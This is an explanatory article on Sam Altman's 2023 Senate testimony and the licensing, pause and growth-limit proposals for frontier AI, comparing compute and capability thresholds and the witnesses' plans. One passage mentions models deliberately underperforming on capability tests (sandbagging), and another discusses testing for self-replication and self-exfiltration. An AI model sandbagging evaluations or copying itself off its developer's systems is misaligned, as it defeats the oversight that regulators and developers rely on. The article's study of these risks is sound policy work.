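# Sam Altman's May 2023 Senate Testimony and the AI Licensing Proposals That Followed

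## Licences, pauses and growth limits

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested to a United States Senate subcommittee that the government might license the most powerful AI models. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, also testified. In September 2023 the subcommittee's two leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for an AI law built around a licensing regime, and Congress was still debating related bills in 2026. Under a licensing regime, a developer needs the government's permission to build or release certain models, and the government can withdraw that permission. Licensing determines who may build AI, which is a separate question from whether it limits how fast AI advances. People easily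 confuse the two because a licence and a limit on the pace of development both make a developer wait.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the hearing. It had eleven members, according to the committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Blumenthal was the chair, and the other Democrats were Amy Klobuchar, Chris Coons, Mazie Hirono, Alex Padilla and Jon Ossoff. Hawley was the senior Republican, and the others were John Kennedy, Marsha Blackburn, Mike Lee and John Cornyn. All but Lee and Cornyn attended, as did four other senators from the full committee, including its chair, Dick Durbin.

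OpenAI had released ChatGPT six months before the hearing. Hawley said the hearing could not have happened a year earlier, because the technology had not yet reached the public. Blumenthal opened with a recording of an imitation of his voice, made by software trained on his floor speeches, reading remarks ChatGPT had written. Much of the urgency came from regret over social media, where Congress, in Blumenthal's words, "failed to seize that moment". He called the hearing the first in a series to write the rules for AI. Durbin was less sure that the Senate was suited to the job, because its founders had meant it to slow things down.

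### Training compute

A law on powerful models needs a way to identify them, and a common measure is training compute, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines as the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. The largest runs now exceed 10^26 operations. Hardware speed is measured separately, in operations per second. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) recounts that Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, singled out computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that speed would need about twelve days at full speed to perform 10^26 operations.

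A compute threshold applies a rule to any model trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. Its advantage is that a developer can calculate the amount before training starts, from the chips and days it has booked. A capability threshold instead applies a rule once a model has a listed ability, such as helping to make a new pathogen. This is closer to what lawmakers worry about, but someone has to test for the ability, and that requires a model that is at least partly trained.

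### Five tools

Registration is the lightest of the tools. It obliges a developer to tell the government about a model, or about itself, without needing the government's permission. Under Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force, a developer training a model above 10^26 operations had to report to the government. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which is in force, as 10^25 operations. Above that threshold, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk and attaches further duties. Neither law made a developer wait for permission to train. Officials also could not readily tell whether a reported figure was true because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, neither law came with an independent technical means of checking.

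A licence adds the power to refuse. The developer applies to an authority, which decides and may later revoke its permission. Altman suggested this kind of licence, tied to a level of capability. The timing of the decision matters a good deal. Many proposals set a release gate, a test or approval that a model must pass before anyone puts it into use. If "use" covers only sale to the public, the developer can still train the model and use it inside the company, including to design its successor. A licence to train takes effect earlier and leaves less room for this.

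A calendar pause halts some AI work for a set length of time, regardless of how any particular developer behaves. An open letter in March 2023 made the six-month version famous. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes one way to enforce a pause. The government would require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. The group concedes that such a pause would be imperfect, because companies might generate and store training data ahead of time, and their engineers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

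A growth limit caps how much training compute or capability may increase in a given period, and lets work continue beneath the cap. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* proposes keeping the growth of training runs worldwide below 0.2 orders of magnitude a year until 2050, a target modelled on the 2°C goal of the Paris climate agreement. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the cap is about 58 per cent a year, or a doubling every 18 months. Such limits are still some way from practice. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to set the pace of progress across the whole frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

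An absolute ceiling is a level of compute or capability that no one may exceed, with or without a licence. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes an agreement under which states would ban training above a set amount of compute and verify one another's compliance by monitoring chips. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* sets out a similar ban as a draft treaty. A compute figure alone does not show which kind of rule applies, because 10^26 operations can be the point at which a developer must report, apply for a licence or stop. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) therefore distinguishes strict thresholds, above which nobody may train, from regulated ones, above which a developer needs a licence or accepts monitoring. The ceilings it collects range from 10^24 to 10^27. The largest known training run listed in mid-2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that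 tracks such figures, was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The lowest ceiling is one five-hundredth of that amount, and the highest is twice that amount.

### A worked example

A hypothetical developer has just trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations and multiplies its training compute by 4 each year. To reach 10^26 operations, it has to grow fivefold. Growing F-fold at a yearly growth factor g takes log F ÷ log g years, so the developer needs log 5 ÷ log 4 = 1.16 years, or about fourteen months. The table shows how each tool changes that time. It also has one column for faster growth and one for a more distant goal of 10^27 operations, which is a fiftyfold increase.

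| Rule | Years to 10^26, growing 4× a year | Years to 10^26, growing 5× a year | Years to 10^27, growing 4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, or registration only | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Licence required at 10^26 | 1.2 plus approval time | 1.0 plus approval time | 2.8 plus approval time |
| Six-month calendar pause | 1.7 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Growth limit of 2× a year | 2.3 | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| Ceiling below 10^26 | never | never | never |

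The pause delays any goal by half a year, while the growth limit causes a longer delay the further away the goal is. Cutting growth from 4 times to 2 times a year doubles the time needed to reach any level, so the delay rises from 1.2 years at 10^26 to 2.8 years at 10^27. Under the 58 per cent annual cap in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, even the first fivefold increase would take about three and a half years.

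The licence requires developers to get approval, but delays them only for as long as approval takes. If the authority takes three months, the training run starts three months late, though a developer that can apply while still preparing the run may avoid the delay. This assumes that the authority eventually grants the licence. If it rejected every applicant, the licence threshold would become a ceiling even though the law had not changed.

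The pause would probably delay developers by less than half a year. The half-year figure assumes that growth stops completely and resumes from the same point. But a developer could keep buying chips and improving its methods during the pause, start the larger run it would by then have been ready for on the day the pause ends, and still reach 10^26 after 1.2 years. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) similarly estimated that if a company delayed one large training run by six weeks while the rest of its research continued, dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of two or three days later, though Lifland thought this estimate was somewhat too low.

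Lifland compared that delay with a rule at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic is to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Lifland projected that a wait of this kind, if kept up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These are medians from one group's model, with wide uncertainty around them. The projected effects of the two delays differ because the 14-day wait recurs with every new model and applies to the research itself, while the six-week delay applies once, to a single run. In this respect, a recurring wait is closer to a growth limit than to a calendar pause, even though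 it is set in days rather than as a percentage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also distinguishes limits from pauses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls for speed limits in law but rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

The growth rate assumed in the example is, if anything, low. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5 times a year since 2020, with a range of 4 to 6, so the example's 4 is at the lower edge. Epoch AI's longer series, which covers many kinds of AI models since 2010, gives 4.4. At 5 times a year, the developer reaches 10^26 in exactly one year, and the growth limit delays it by 1.3 years instead of 1.2. Unlike a pause, a growth limit causes a longer delay when the field is growing faster.

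The starting point is now more outdated than the rate. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 became the first model above 10^26 in February 2025, and that about 30 models will have passed that mark by the start of 2027. Lawmakers set the threshold in 2023 to cover models trained with more compute than any that then existed, but it now covers many. Unless someone amends the number, a licence requirement at 10^26 will apply to more models every year, and a ceiling at 10^26 would now require companies to give up models they already have.

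Compute also understates progress, because better methods achieve the same performance with fewer operations. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) puts the saving at about a factor of 3 a year. If that rate continued and a ceiling permanently held the developer at 2 × 10^25 operations, the developer would still take only about a year and a half (log 5 ÷ log 3 years) to reach the performance that initially required 10^26.

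A ceiling might also slow the discovery of better methods, since researchers need compute for their experiments. The same paper tested this by working out how many of a set of known techniques researchers could still have found under caps of various sizes. It concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The regime in *The Closing Window* therefore also restricts research that would make AI more capable in general, which is much more intrusive to police than a count of operations.

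### Five questions for any proposal

The proposals, from Altman's testimony to the bills of 2026, combine licences, pauses and growth limits in different ways, often under other names. They can be classified by asking five questions about each.

1. What triggers the rule? It may be an amount of compute, a capability, a particular use of AI, or a company's size. A trigger fixed in the text of a law covers more models each year as training grows.
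2. What does the rule forbid until the developer meets it? Training, release and internal use are three separate activities, and a rule that blocks one may leave the others alone. Under registration the developer risks a penalty for silence, but the model goes ahead.
3. Who decides? An official with discretion can tighten or loosen a rule that reads the same on paper. Where the developer certifies its own compliance, nobody outside the company has said yes.
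4. Does the rule contain a rate or a length of time? "No more than double in a year" is a rate, and "for six months" or "14 days after training" is a length of time. Without either, the rule has no speed limit in it, however strict its tests.
5. Could it slow progress indirectly? Queues for approval, the cost of audits and the fear of lawsuits can all delay a model.

The fifth question takes the most judgement, since almost any duty delays somebody. The answer depends on whether the delay falls on the most advanced developer and recurs with each new model. A company that can carry on with its next training project during a three-month review loses three months of sales but perhaps no progress. If the review must finish before the next project may begin, it adds three months to every generation of models, and the licence starts to work like a growth limit.

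## Altman's proposal for a licence above a capability threshold

Altman put his proposal to the Senate several times in May and June 2023, with changes in wording that affect what it would require. In his written statement for the hearing, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing AI models above a "crucial threshold of capabilities".

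The word "or" leaves unclear whether the government could refuse permission, which it could do under a licence but not under registration. A senator could have cited Altman's sentence in support of a bill for either one. In the opening remarks he read aloud, Altman instead said "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" and did not mention registration. Both versions cover development as well as release, so a company could need a licence before it trains a model, not only before it releases one.

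The rest of the written statement is about what a covered developer would have to do. It would test its models internally and externally before release and publish the results. Many kinds of experts would be able to help write the standards and update them regularly, and governments would look for ways to apply licensing worldwide. Much of this resembled what OpenAI said it had already done with GPT-4, its newest model at the time. The company had spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4 before release and had brought in outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red teaming.

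### What Altman told Graham and Kennedy

Senator Lindsey Graham, the full committee's senior Republican, asked Altman whether the tools OpenAI was building should need a licence. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Altman answered, "Yes. We've been calling for this." Graham then proposed an agency that could also take the licence away, and Altman replied that this should clearly be among its powers.

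John Kennedy later asked each witness for two or three specific rules they would adopt if they were king or queen for a day. Altman's three-part answer is the most complete outline of the proposal in the hearing.

The first part was a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", can withdraw the licence, and makes sure developers comply with safety standards. "Effort" is a looser word than "models", which Altman had used in his opening remarks, and he did not say whether the agency would license developers or individual models. It could license a company or project once, as governments license banks, and let it train successive models under the same licence. Or it could license each model separately, as drug regulators approve each drug. Only the second design would repeat any licensing delay with every generation of models.

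The second part was a set of safety standards built on tests for dangerous capabilities. Altman's example was a test of whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", which means making working copies of itself and moving them off its developer's computers without permission. A model would have to pass specific tests after training and before anyone deployed it.

Altman put the check earlier in development when he answered Hawley. He rejected a six-month pause and said that what mattered was safety standards a model must pass "before training". Since a model can't be tested before it exists, such a standard has to examine something else, such as the previous model, the developer's security or a forecast of what the new model will be able to do. Altman did not say which he had in mind, and he did not reconcile this answer with his other one in the transcript.

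The third part of Altman's proposal was independent audits. Experts from outside both the company and the agency would judge whether a model met the stated safety thresholds and "these percentages of performance on question X or Y". This wording implies published pass marks. Kennedy asked Altman to send the details.

OpenAI returned its written answers to the committee on 22 June 2023. Kennedy had asked for a specific list of tests that a model must pass before deployment. *Questions for the Record* (Altman, 2023) describes OpenAI's review process but gives no such list. The company sometimes set numerical targets, such as refusing a certain percentage of outputs in a risk category. At other times it judged whether its understanding of the risks had "converged" to a reasonably stable point. OpenAI had proposed pass marks but, in mid-2023, did not have a full set of its own. An outside auditor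 can check a percentage, but would find it much harder to certify that a company's understanding has converged.

### Where to draw the line

Jon Ossoff asked what exactly the law would regulate. Altman said the easiest approach would be to require a licence for models trained with more than a set amount of compute, though he was not sure this was the best way. The amount would have to change, and might go up or down. It would go down as researchers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred to define "capability thresholds", which he thought would be harder but more accurate. A model with certain capabilities would need a licence, and Congress would decide which capabilities counted.

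Ossoff asked Altman to name some of these capabilities. Altman wanted to send a considered reply later, but when pressed he named models that can persuade or manipulate people, or influence what they do and believe, and models that could help create novel biological agents. He offered these examples "in the spirit of just opining", so they are better read as illustrations than as a draft of the law. He had already described a test for a third ability, self-replication, to Kennedy.

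Altman was right that a compute threshold has to change over time. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 3 a year, as estimated earlier, they cut it by a factor of about 47 in three and a half years. A threshold of 10^26 operations set in mid-2023 would then have to fall to about 2 × 10^24 by the end of 2026 to cover models of the same ability.

However, if the threshold is lowered to track a fixed level of ability, it ends up covering the small firms that Altman wanted to leave alone. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that the compute for a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, and that the cost rises in proportion to the compute. At those prices, a run of 2 × 10^24 operations costs about $1.4 million, which a startup can afford, and chips have become cheaper since.

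Heim and Koessler list several reasons to raise the threshold rather than lower it. Regulators may learn that the models it covers are fairly harmless, society may get better at coping with them, or more developers may exceed the threshold than the regulator can supervise. Whether it should rise or fall depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to catch models that pose a particular danger should fall as methods improve, unless defences improve as well, while one meant to catch the most advanced models of the day should rise as those models advance.

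### Before training or after it

Heim and Koessler show how a developer can calculate its compute before training, using the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. In a week, one chip can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations, so 20,000 of them would need about 26 weeks to reach 10^26. Real chips run below their top speed, but a company about to spend tens of millions of dollars has good reason to work out the true figure in advance. The companies that rent out the chips can check that figure without seeing the model or its data.

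Capabilities are harder to know in advance. A developer can try to forecast them, but Heim and Koessler considered such forecasts highly unreliable. They also rated a third measure, effective compute, which adjusts the count of operations for improvements in algorithms. This adjustment addresses Altman's worry about efficiency, but calculating it requires measuring the finished model's performance.

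| Feature, as rated in *Training Compute Thresholds* | Training compute | Capability tests | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | Medium | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Ease of measurement | High | Medium | Medium |
| Difficulty of circumvention | High | Low to medium | Medium |
| Known before training | Yes | No | No |
| Outsiders can verify it | High | Medium | Medium |

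The ratings are a first pass by two researchers, but they support Altman's description of compute as the easier threshold and capability as the more accurate one. They also show that capability tests are easier to cheat, which he did not mention. A company can choose favourable tests or train a model to do badly on them, and a model might underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Small changes in the wording of a question can also change the result a lot. If a tester fails to get a model to help build a weapon, the model may lack the ability, or the tester may not have asked well enough.

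*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds the objection that a list of dangerous capabilities covers only the dangers somebody has thought of, which better testing would not change. A model above a compute threshold is covered even if nobody has listed its most dangerous ability. The paper would still use capability tests, but to set the compute threshold.

Compute is also an incomplete measure of capability, and one gap has grown since 2024. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the large initial run in which a model learns from most of its data. At the time, later stages usually took about 1 per cent as much compute. But those stages could improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more compute in pre-training would, and developers now run some of them at very large scale. The count also leaves out compute used after release, when a model can do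 better by computing for longer on each question. Ansari surveyed the existing compute thresholds and found that none attaches a duty to that use.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure. Heim and Koessler propose using a compute threshold to pick out models that might be dangerous, then capability tests to determine what safeguards each one needs. This sequence suits a two-stage licence, in which the application to train would depend on compute and the application to release would depend on test results. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that a compute threshold can trigger an audit before the training run begins. Altman's answers included the parts of this design, since he asked for control over both development and release and named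 both kinds of threshold. However, he presented the thresholds to Ossoff as alternatives, and a licence with only a capability threshold would mostly govern release.

A licence above a capability threshold would govern training as well as release, because developers can test a model while they are still training it. In August 2026 OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own safety rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives this as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other was a security incident that also involved the company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning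 run was still on hold when the post was published. A capability threshold had thus helped to delay training, although OpenAI acted voluntarily. Reinforcement learning usually follows pre-training, so a count of pre-training compute would not include the run on hold.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that American and European regulators have since based their thresholds on training compute, while the leading developers have written capability thresholds into their own safety policies. Altman preferred capability thresholds, but under these policies each developer decides for itself whether it has crossed one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with Californian and European rules, depends on the compute thresholds in those laws, whereas its Preparedness Framework, which contains the company's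 own rules on severe risks, does not. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with policies that use capability thresholds.

### Could anyone test for the three abilities?

Researchers can measure a model's persuasiveness directly by having people talk to it and recording whether their opinions change. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published a study of AI persuasion in *Science* with more than 76,000 participants. A threshold is harder to set, because advertisements and friends also influence people's beliefs, and so did the chatbots of 2023. At the hearing, Marcus cited an unpublished study in which language models with opinions had changed their users' views. Read literally, Altman's wording would have required a licence for models already on the market, although he told another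 senator that licensing was not meant for those models. A workable rule would have to specify how much persuasion requires a licence and what to compare it with.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats, a list close to Altman's examples. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company would deal with the risk in other ways, such as by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and investigating misuse. If a law had copied Altman's list in 2023, OpenAI could not have made this change on its own.

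**Novel biological agents.** The danger here is clearer, but the test is less direct. Nobody can responsibly run the full experiment, which would end with a new pathogen, so evaluators test separate steps, such as planning an experiment or correcting a laboratory mistake, and then judge what success at those steps would mean for the whole. They also have to check whether people do better with the model than with a textbook and a search engine. Such tests have still produced usable warnings. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI concluded that some of the barriers that had limited risky research to trained specialists were "eroding". However, that finding describes a gradual change, and a licensing law has to specify the point at which a developer needs a licence.

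**Self-replication and self-exfiltration.** Testers can give a model a closed network and see whether it can copy itself to another machine. OpenAI had a rough precedent, since the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had made a preliminary evaluation before GPT-4's release of whether the model could carry out certain autonomous actions. Two years later, AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests for self-replication, described such evaluations as relatively scarce. OpenAI's April 2025 update put autonomous replication among its research categories, which are for risks that do not yet meet its criteria for full tracking. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by a trade association, says that AISI found skills related to self-replication increasing, but no evidence of harmful or spontaneous behaviour. A law would therefore also have to specify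 whether it applies to what a model can do when testers ask or to what it does unasked. Altman's wording, about whether a model can replicate, suggests the former.

Of the three capabilities, self-replication probably comes closest to having a pass-or-fail test. Persuasion is the best measured, but where to set its limit is the least obvious. The case for a licence is strong for biological agents, but the agency would have to rely more on expert judgement than Altman's talk of percentages suggests.

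### Future models, small firms and open source

Mazie Hirono told Altman that she could not imagine a licensing scheme able to regulate something so vast. He answered that licensing was for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is generally smarter than humans, and not for what models could do at the time. He said reaching AGI might take a long time, but that he was not sure. Hirono had also raised an existing problem, a fake picture of Donald Trump's arrest. For that, Altman suggested requiring labels on AI-generated images, and Hirono pointed out that this needed no licence.

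The proposal would therefore have put no immediate restriction on anyone, including OpenAI. The agency would have had time to hire staff and develop tests. But someone would have had to decide when models had become capable enough to require a licence, and a capability threshold that nobody yet knew how to measure would not have been a reliable guide. A compute threshold just above the largest model of 2023 would have been cruder, but it would have applied automatically once a model exceeded it.

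Altman also wanted to protect small companies, independent researchers and open-source projects, which publish their models for others to download and change. He told Peter Welch that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and he warned against burdens that a company like OpenAI could handle but a smaller one could not. This was partly a response to the suspicion that a licence would serve OpenAI's own interests, which critics pressed harder after the hearing.

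Altman's proposed exemption depended on what a model could do, not on who had made it, so a startup whose model crossed the threshold would have needed a licence. He thought some duties should apply below the threshold too, since smaller models could still cause great harm. Six days after the hearing, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever went further with the exemption in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), writing that companies and open-source projects should be able to develop models below a significant capability threshold without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits".

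Withdrawing a licence would have been hard to enforce against open-source models above the threshold. An agency can order a company to shut down a model that runs on the company's own computers, but it cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. No senator asked Altman about this problem, which might have led a cautious agency to refuse a licence to any open model above the threshold.

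### What the written answers left open

Altman made his most careful statement on licensing in his written answers of June 2023, using the same words to Kennedy and Dick Durbin. He wrote that OpenAI supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models, whereas in May he had joined the requirements with "or". Licensees could be required to assess risks before deployment and adopt the best available security and safeguards. Altman compared this to licensing in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking.

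They also admit that much of the design was missing. The "many open questions" included "precisely how to define such models" and how to avoid burdening smaller firms unnecessarily. Ossoff had asked the first question five weeks earlier. A bill must answer it, because developers need to be able to tell whether they need a licence before they break the law by not having one.

The answers partly define the threshold. Models requiring a licence would probably have greater abilities than any that developers had "previously shown to be safe". Unlike the fixed list of abilities Altman had given Ossoff, this threshold would rise each time developers showed a more capable model to be safe. The newest and most capable models would always need a licence, while small firms working well behind the leaders would not. But someone would still have to compare the abilities of a model that does not yet exist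 with those of earlier ones. OpenAI's own review process had the same difficulty, and dealt with it partly by considering compute. A special safety board examined models likely to have much greater capabilities, often, according to the answers, because of "significantly superior compute resources" or other technical features of their training. In practice, the company was using compute, which is easy to measure, to help decide when to assess capabilities, which are a more accurate measure.

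The written answers do not mention a limit on growth, such as a yearly cap on compute or capability or a minimum time between models. After licensing, they cover copyright, children's safety, legal liability and payment for artists, and end with an explanation of how models learn from their training data. Altman came closest to proposing a limit on growth in his oral testimony. When Ossoff asked whether the law should forbid certain capabilities or only harmful acts, Altman said both, and that there should be "limits on what a deployed model is capable of". Such a limit could keep a dangerous model off the market, but it would not restrict how fast a company trained more capable ones.

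OpenAI raised the idea of a growth limit before and after the hearing. In February 2023, its *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute" for new models. Altman's written testimony cites this post in a note, but only to support a sentence about increasing caution. After the hearing, *Governance of superintelligence* suggested that the leading developers could agree, with the backing of a new international organisation, to hold the growth of capability at the frontier to "a certain rate per year". Both posts proposed agreements among developers without specifying a figure, and neither proposal was put to the senators as a request for legislation.

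## What Marcus, Montgomery and the senators proposed

Gary Marcus agreed with Altman that some AI systems should need approval before release, but he would have selected them by how many people they would reach, rather than by how powerful they were. His plan would have required approval for a weak chatbot with a huge audience, which Altman's would not. It would not have required any review of a powerful model that its developer kept for its own use, although the developer would have needed a licence under Altman's plan.

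### Marcus's review before wide release

When Kennedy asked each witness for specific rules, Marcus first proposed a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses to decide whether companies may sell new drugs in the United States. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he says that if a product is going to 100 million people, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it".

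Marcus told Hirono that to get a licence, a developer would have to make a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the product's benefits outweigh its harms. Qualified outside scientists would then judge whether the developer had dealt with enough of the dangers. Altman's auditors would instead have checked a model against stated thresholds. Reviewers of a safety case can ask about dangers that no test covers, though they may reach different verdicts on the same evidence. Marcus's proposal, unlike Altman's outline, also weighed benefits against risks, so it could allow a risky product that did enough good, as the FDA does with drugs that have serious side effects.

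Marcus's example was Auto-GPT, an open-source program that gave a language model access to the internet and to source code. He wanted an outside agency to be reassured about cybersecurity before anyone released such a program. Auto-GPT was software built around an existing model, so a test of the model alone might have missed what the combination could do. It was also a hard case for his plan, because anyone could download it and its author could hardly have known whether it would reach a thousand people or 100 million.

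Marcus used the figure of 100 million as an illustration and did not propose an exact threshold. A law based on audience size would have to account for products that start small and grow. It could require the review at launch, based on a forecast of the product's audience, or when the product approached the threshold, in which case the developer might have to stop accepting new users until the reviewers finished.

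Marcus's second rule called for an agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them. He had in mind Microsoft's recent chatbot Sydney, which had advised the journalist Kevin Roose to get a divorce. Developers had pulled two earlier systems, Tay and Meta's Galactica, after problems, and Marcus said he would have temporarily withdrawn Sydney too. Microsoft kept it on the market, a decision that an agency with recall power could have overruled.

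Marcus's third proposal was public funding for research on trustworthy AI, because he thought current methods were poor at making models honest or ethical. Developers labelled examples of harmful content, and the system compared new requests with them. He considered this approach too narrow to capture what harm means. If he was right, it would have been hard to write a convincing safety case for any 2023 chatbot, and a strict agency might have approved very few.

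Reviewers would also need to see a model's training data. If the test questions were in it, the model might have memorised the answers, and a high score would be weak evidence of how it handled new problems. Marcus wanted an enforcement body that could inspect the data and run its own tests, though he did not think the public had to see all of the data.

Marcus told Durbin that existing regulators could do part of the work, naming the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). But he thought the country probably needed a Cabinet-level organisation, whose head would sit with the heads of the main government departments, because there were so many risks and so much to keep up with.

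Marcus also wanted an international agency, which he had proposed in an essay for *The Economist*. Partly addressing the companies, he argued that if some 190 countries each set their own rules, a developer might have to train a separate model for each one, which would take a lot of money and energy. He admitted that the diplomacy was beyond his expertise. The senators and witnesses suggested different kinds of international body. Marcus mentioned CERN, the European physics laboratory, as a model for shared safety research. Coons suggested the United Nations panel that assesses the evidence on climate change. Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and is the only one of the three that checks whether rules are being followed.

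The review Marcus proposed would have let a developer train its next model while waiting for approval of the last one. He himself distinguished research from deployment when the senators discussed a pause.

### Montgomery's precision regulation

Christina Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. IBM calls this precision regulation, and she described four parts. The strictest rules would apply to the uses with the greatest risks. The government would clearly define which uses counted as high-risk. People would have to be told when they were dealing with an AI system, and could ask for a human instead. Companies would have to assess the impact of high-risk systems, test them for bias, and attest that they had done so.

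The last requirement is the most demanding, but it is not a licence, because a company that attests to its own assessment does not need an official to agree with it. Montgomery also urged companies to appoint a senior official for AI ethics and set up an ethics board, as IBM had, but she presented these as steps for industry, not as part of the four-part law.

Kennedy pressed Montgomery for specifics. She named disclosure of a model's training data and performance, and pointed to the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, which would outlaw a few uses as too dangerous. When he asked whether she meant a law that permits some uses and forbids others, she replied that Congress needed to define the highest-risk ones. She had already told Coons that elections were one area where disclosure should be required for algorithms.

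The three witnesses' plans would have covered quite different products. The table gives a few hypothetical cases, where "less capable" means below whatever threshold Congress might have set for Altman's licence.

| Hypothetical case | Altman | Marcus | Montgomery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A highly capable model that a company uses only for its own research | Licence | No review | No special duty, unless that use is listed as high-risk |
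| A less capable chatbot for 100 million people | No licence | Safety review, then monitoring | Users must know it is an AI |
| A less capable model that ranks job applicants for one employer | No licence | No review | Impact assessment, if hiring is listed as high-risk |

Hirono doubted that anyone could regulate a general model by its use. She said the same tool could write a funny joke or produce material for election fraud, and she did not see how regulators could tell these uses apart under Montgomery's approach. Her objection is a good one, because precision regulation works best when an organisation uses AI for a declared purpose, such as a bank deciding whom to lend to. The bank can assess its system for that purpose, and a regulator knows what to check. But someone using a chatbot for fraud won't file an impact assessment, and the chatbot's developer can't list in advance everything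 its customers will ask for.

Montgomery said that companies should be accountable for AI they deploy that spreads misinformation about elections. But a company can only meet that duty by controlling what its chatbot will produce for anyone, and a rule requiring this is close to regulating the technology itself rather than its uses. The draft European law that Montgomery praised sorted AI by use. The final law kept that approach and added duties for general-purpose models.

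Senator Alex Padilla nevertheless gave a reason to consider how AI is used. He did not want excitement over chatbots to make lawmakers forget other AI, such as the software that already corrected spelling and suggested replies on ordinary smartphones. Altman's proposed licence would have excluded nearly all of these other systems, including those that make decisions about people's lives.

### From "I don't think so" to a qualified yes

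Graham asked all three witnesses whether an agency more nimble than Congress should oversee AI. Altman and Marcus agreed at once. Montgomery said she "would have some nuances" and wanted to build on existing regulators. When Graham asked again whether there should be an agency for the technology, she answered, "I don't think so." But when asked whether these tools should need a licence, she replied, "some of them, potentially, yes". The two answers are compatible, because an existing regulator could license a few dangerous uses in its own field. Graham did not give her time to explain this, and said he could not understand how anyone could think such a transformative technology needed no agency.

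Montgomery told Coons a few minutes later that setting up a new body might slow action on existing risks, and that current regulators had made clear they could act in their own areas. Coons objected that these regulators were short of resources and lacked many of the legal powers they needed. She agreed, which weakened her case for relying on them, at least until Congress gave them more money and authority.

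Booker questioned Montgomery more gently. He said several federal agencies regulate cars, each dealing with a different problem, and asked whether she could imagine AI needing something similar, such as the nimble monitoring agency Marcus wanted. "Oh, absolutely," she said. He then asked whether she would encourage Congress to work out the right agency. She said she would encourage Congress to understand the technology and to have the skills and resources to regulate its uses and follow new risks, and ended with "So, yes."

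Montgomery's yes to Booker was support for a government that could enforce precision regulation. She did not endorse an agency that licensed models, and her answer still referred to "the uses of the technology". Welch, who spoke next, continued to count only two of the three witnesses as supporters of a new agency.

### The senators on licences and lawsuits

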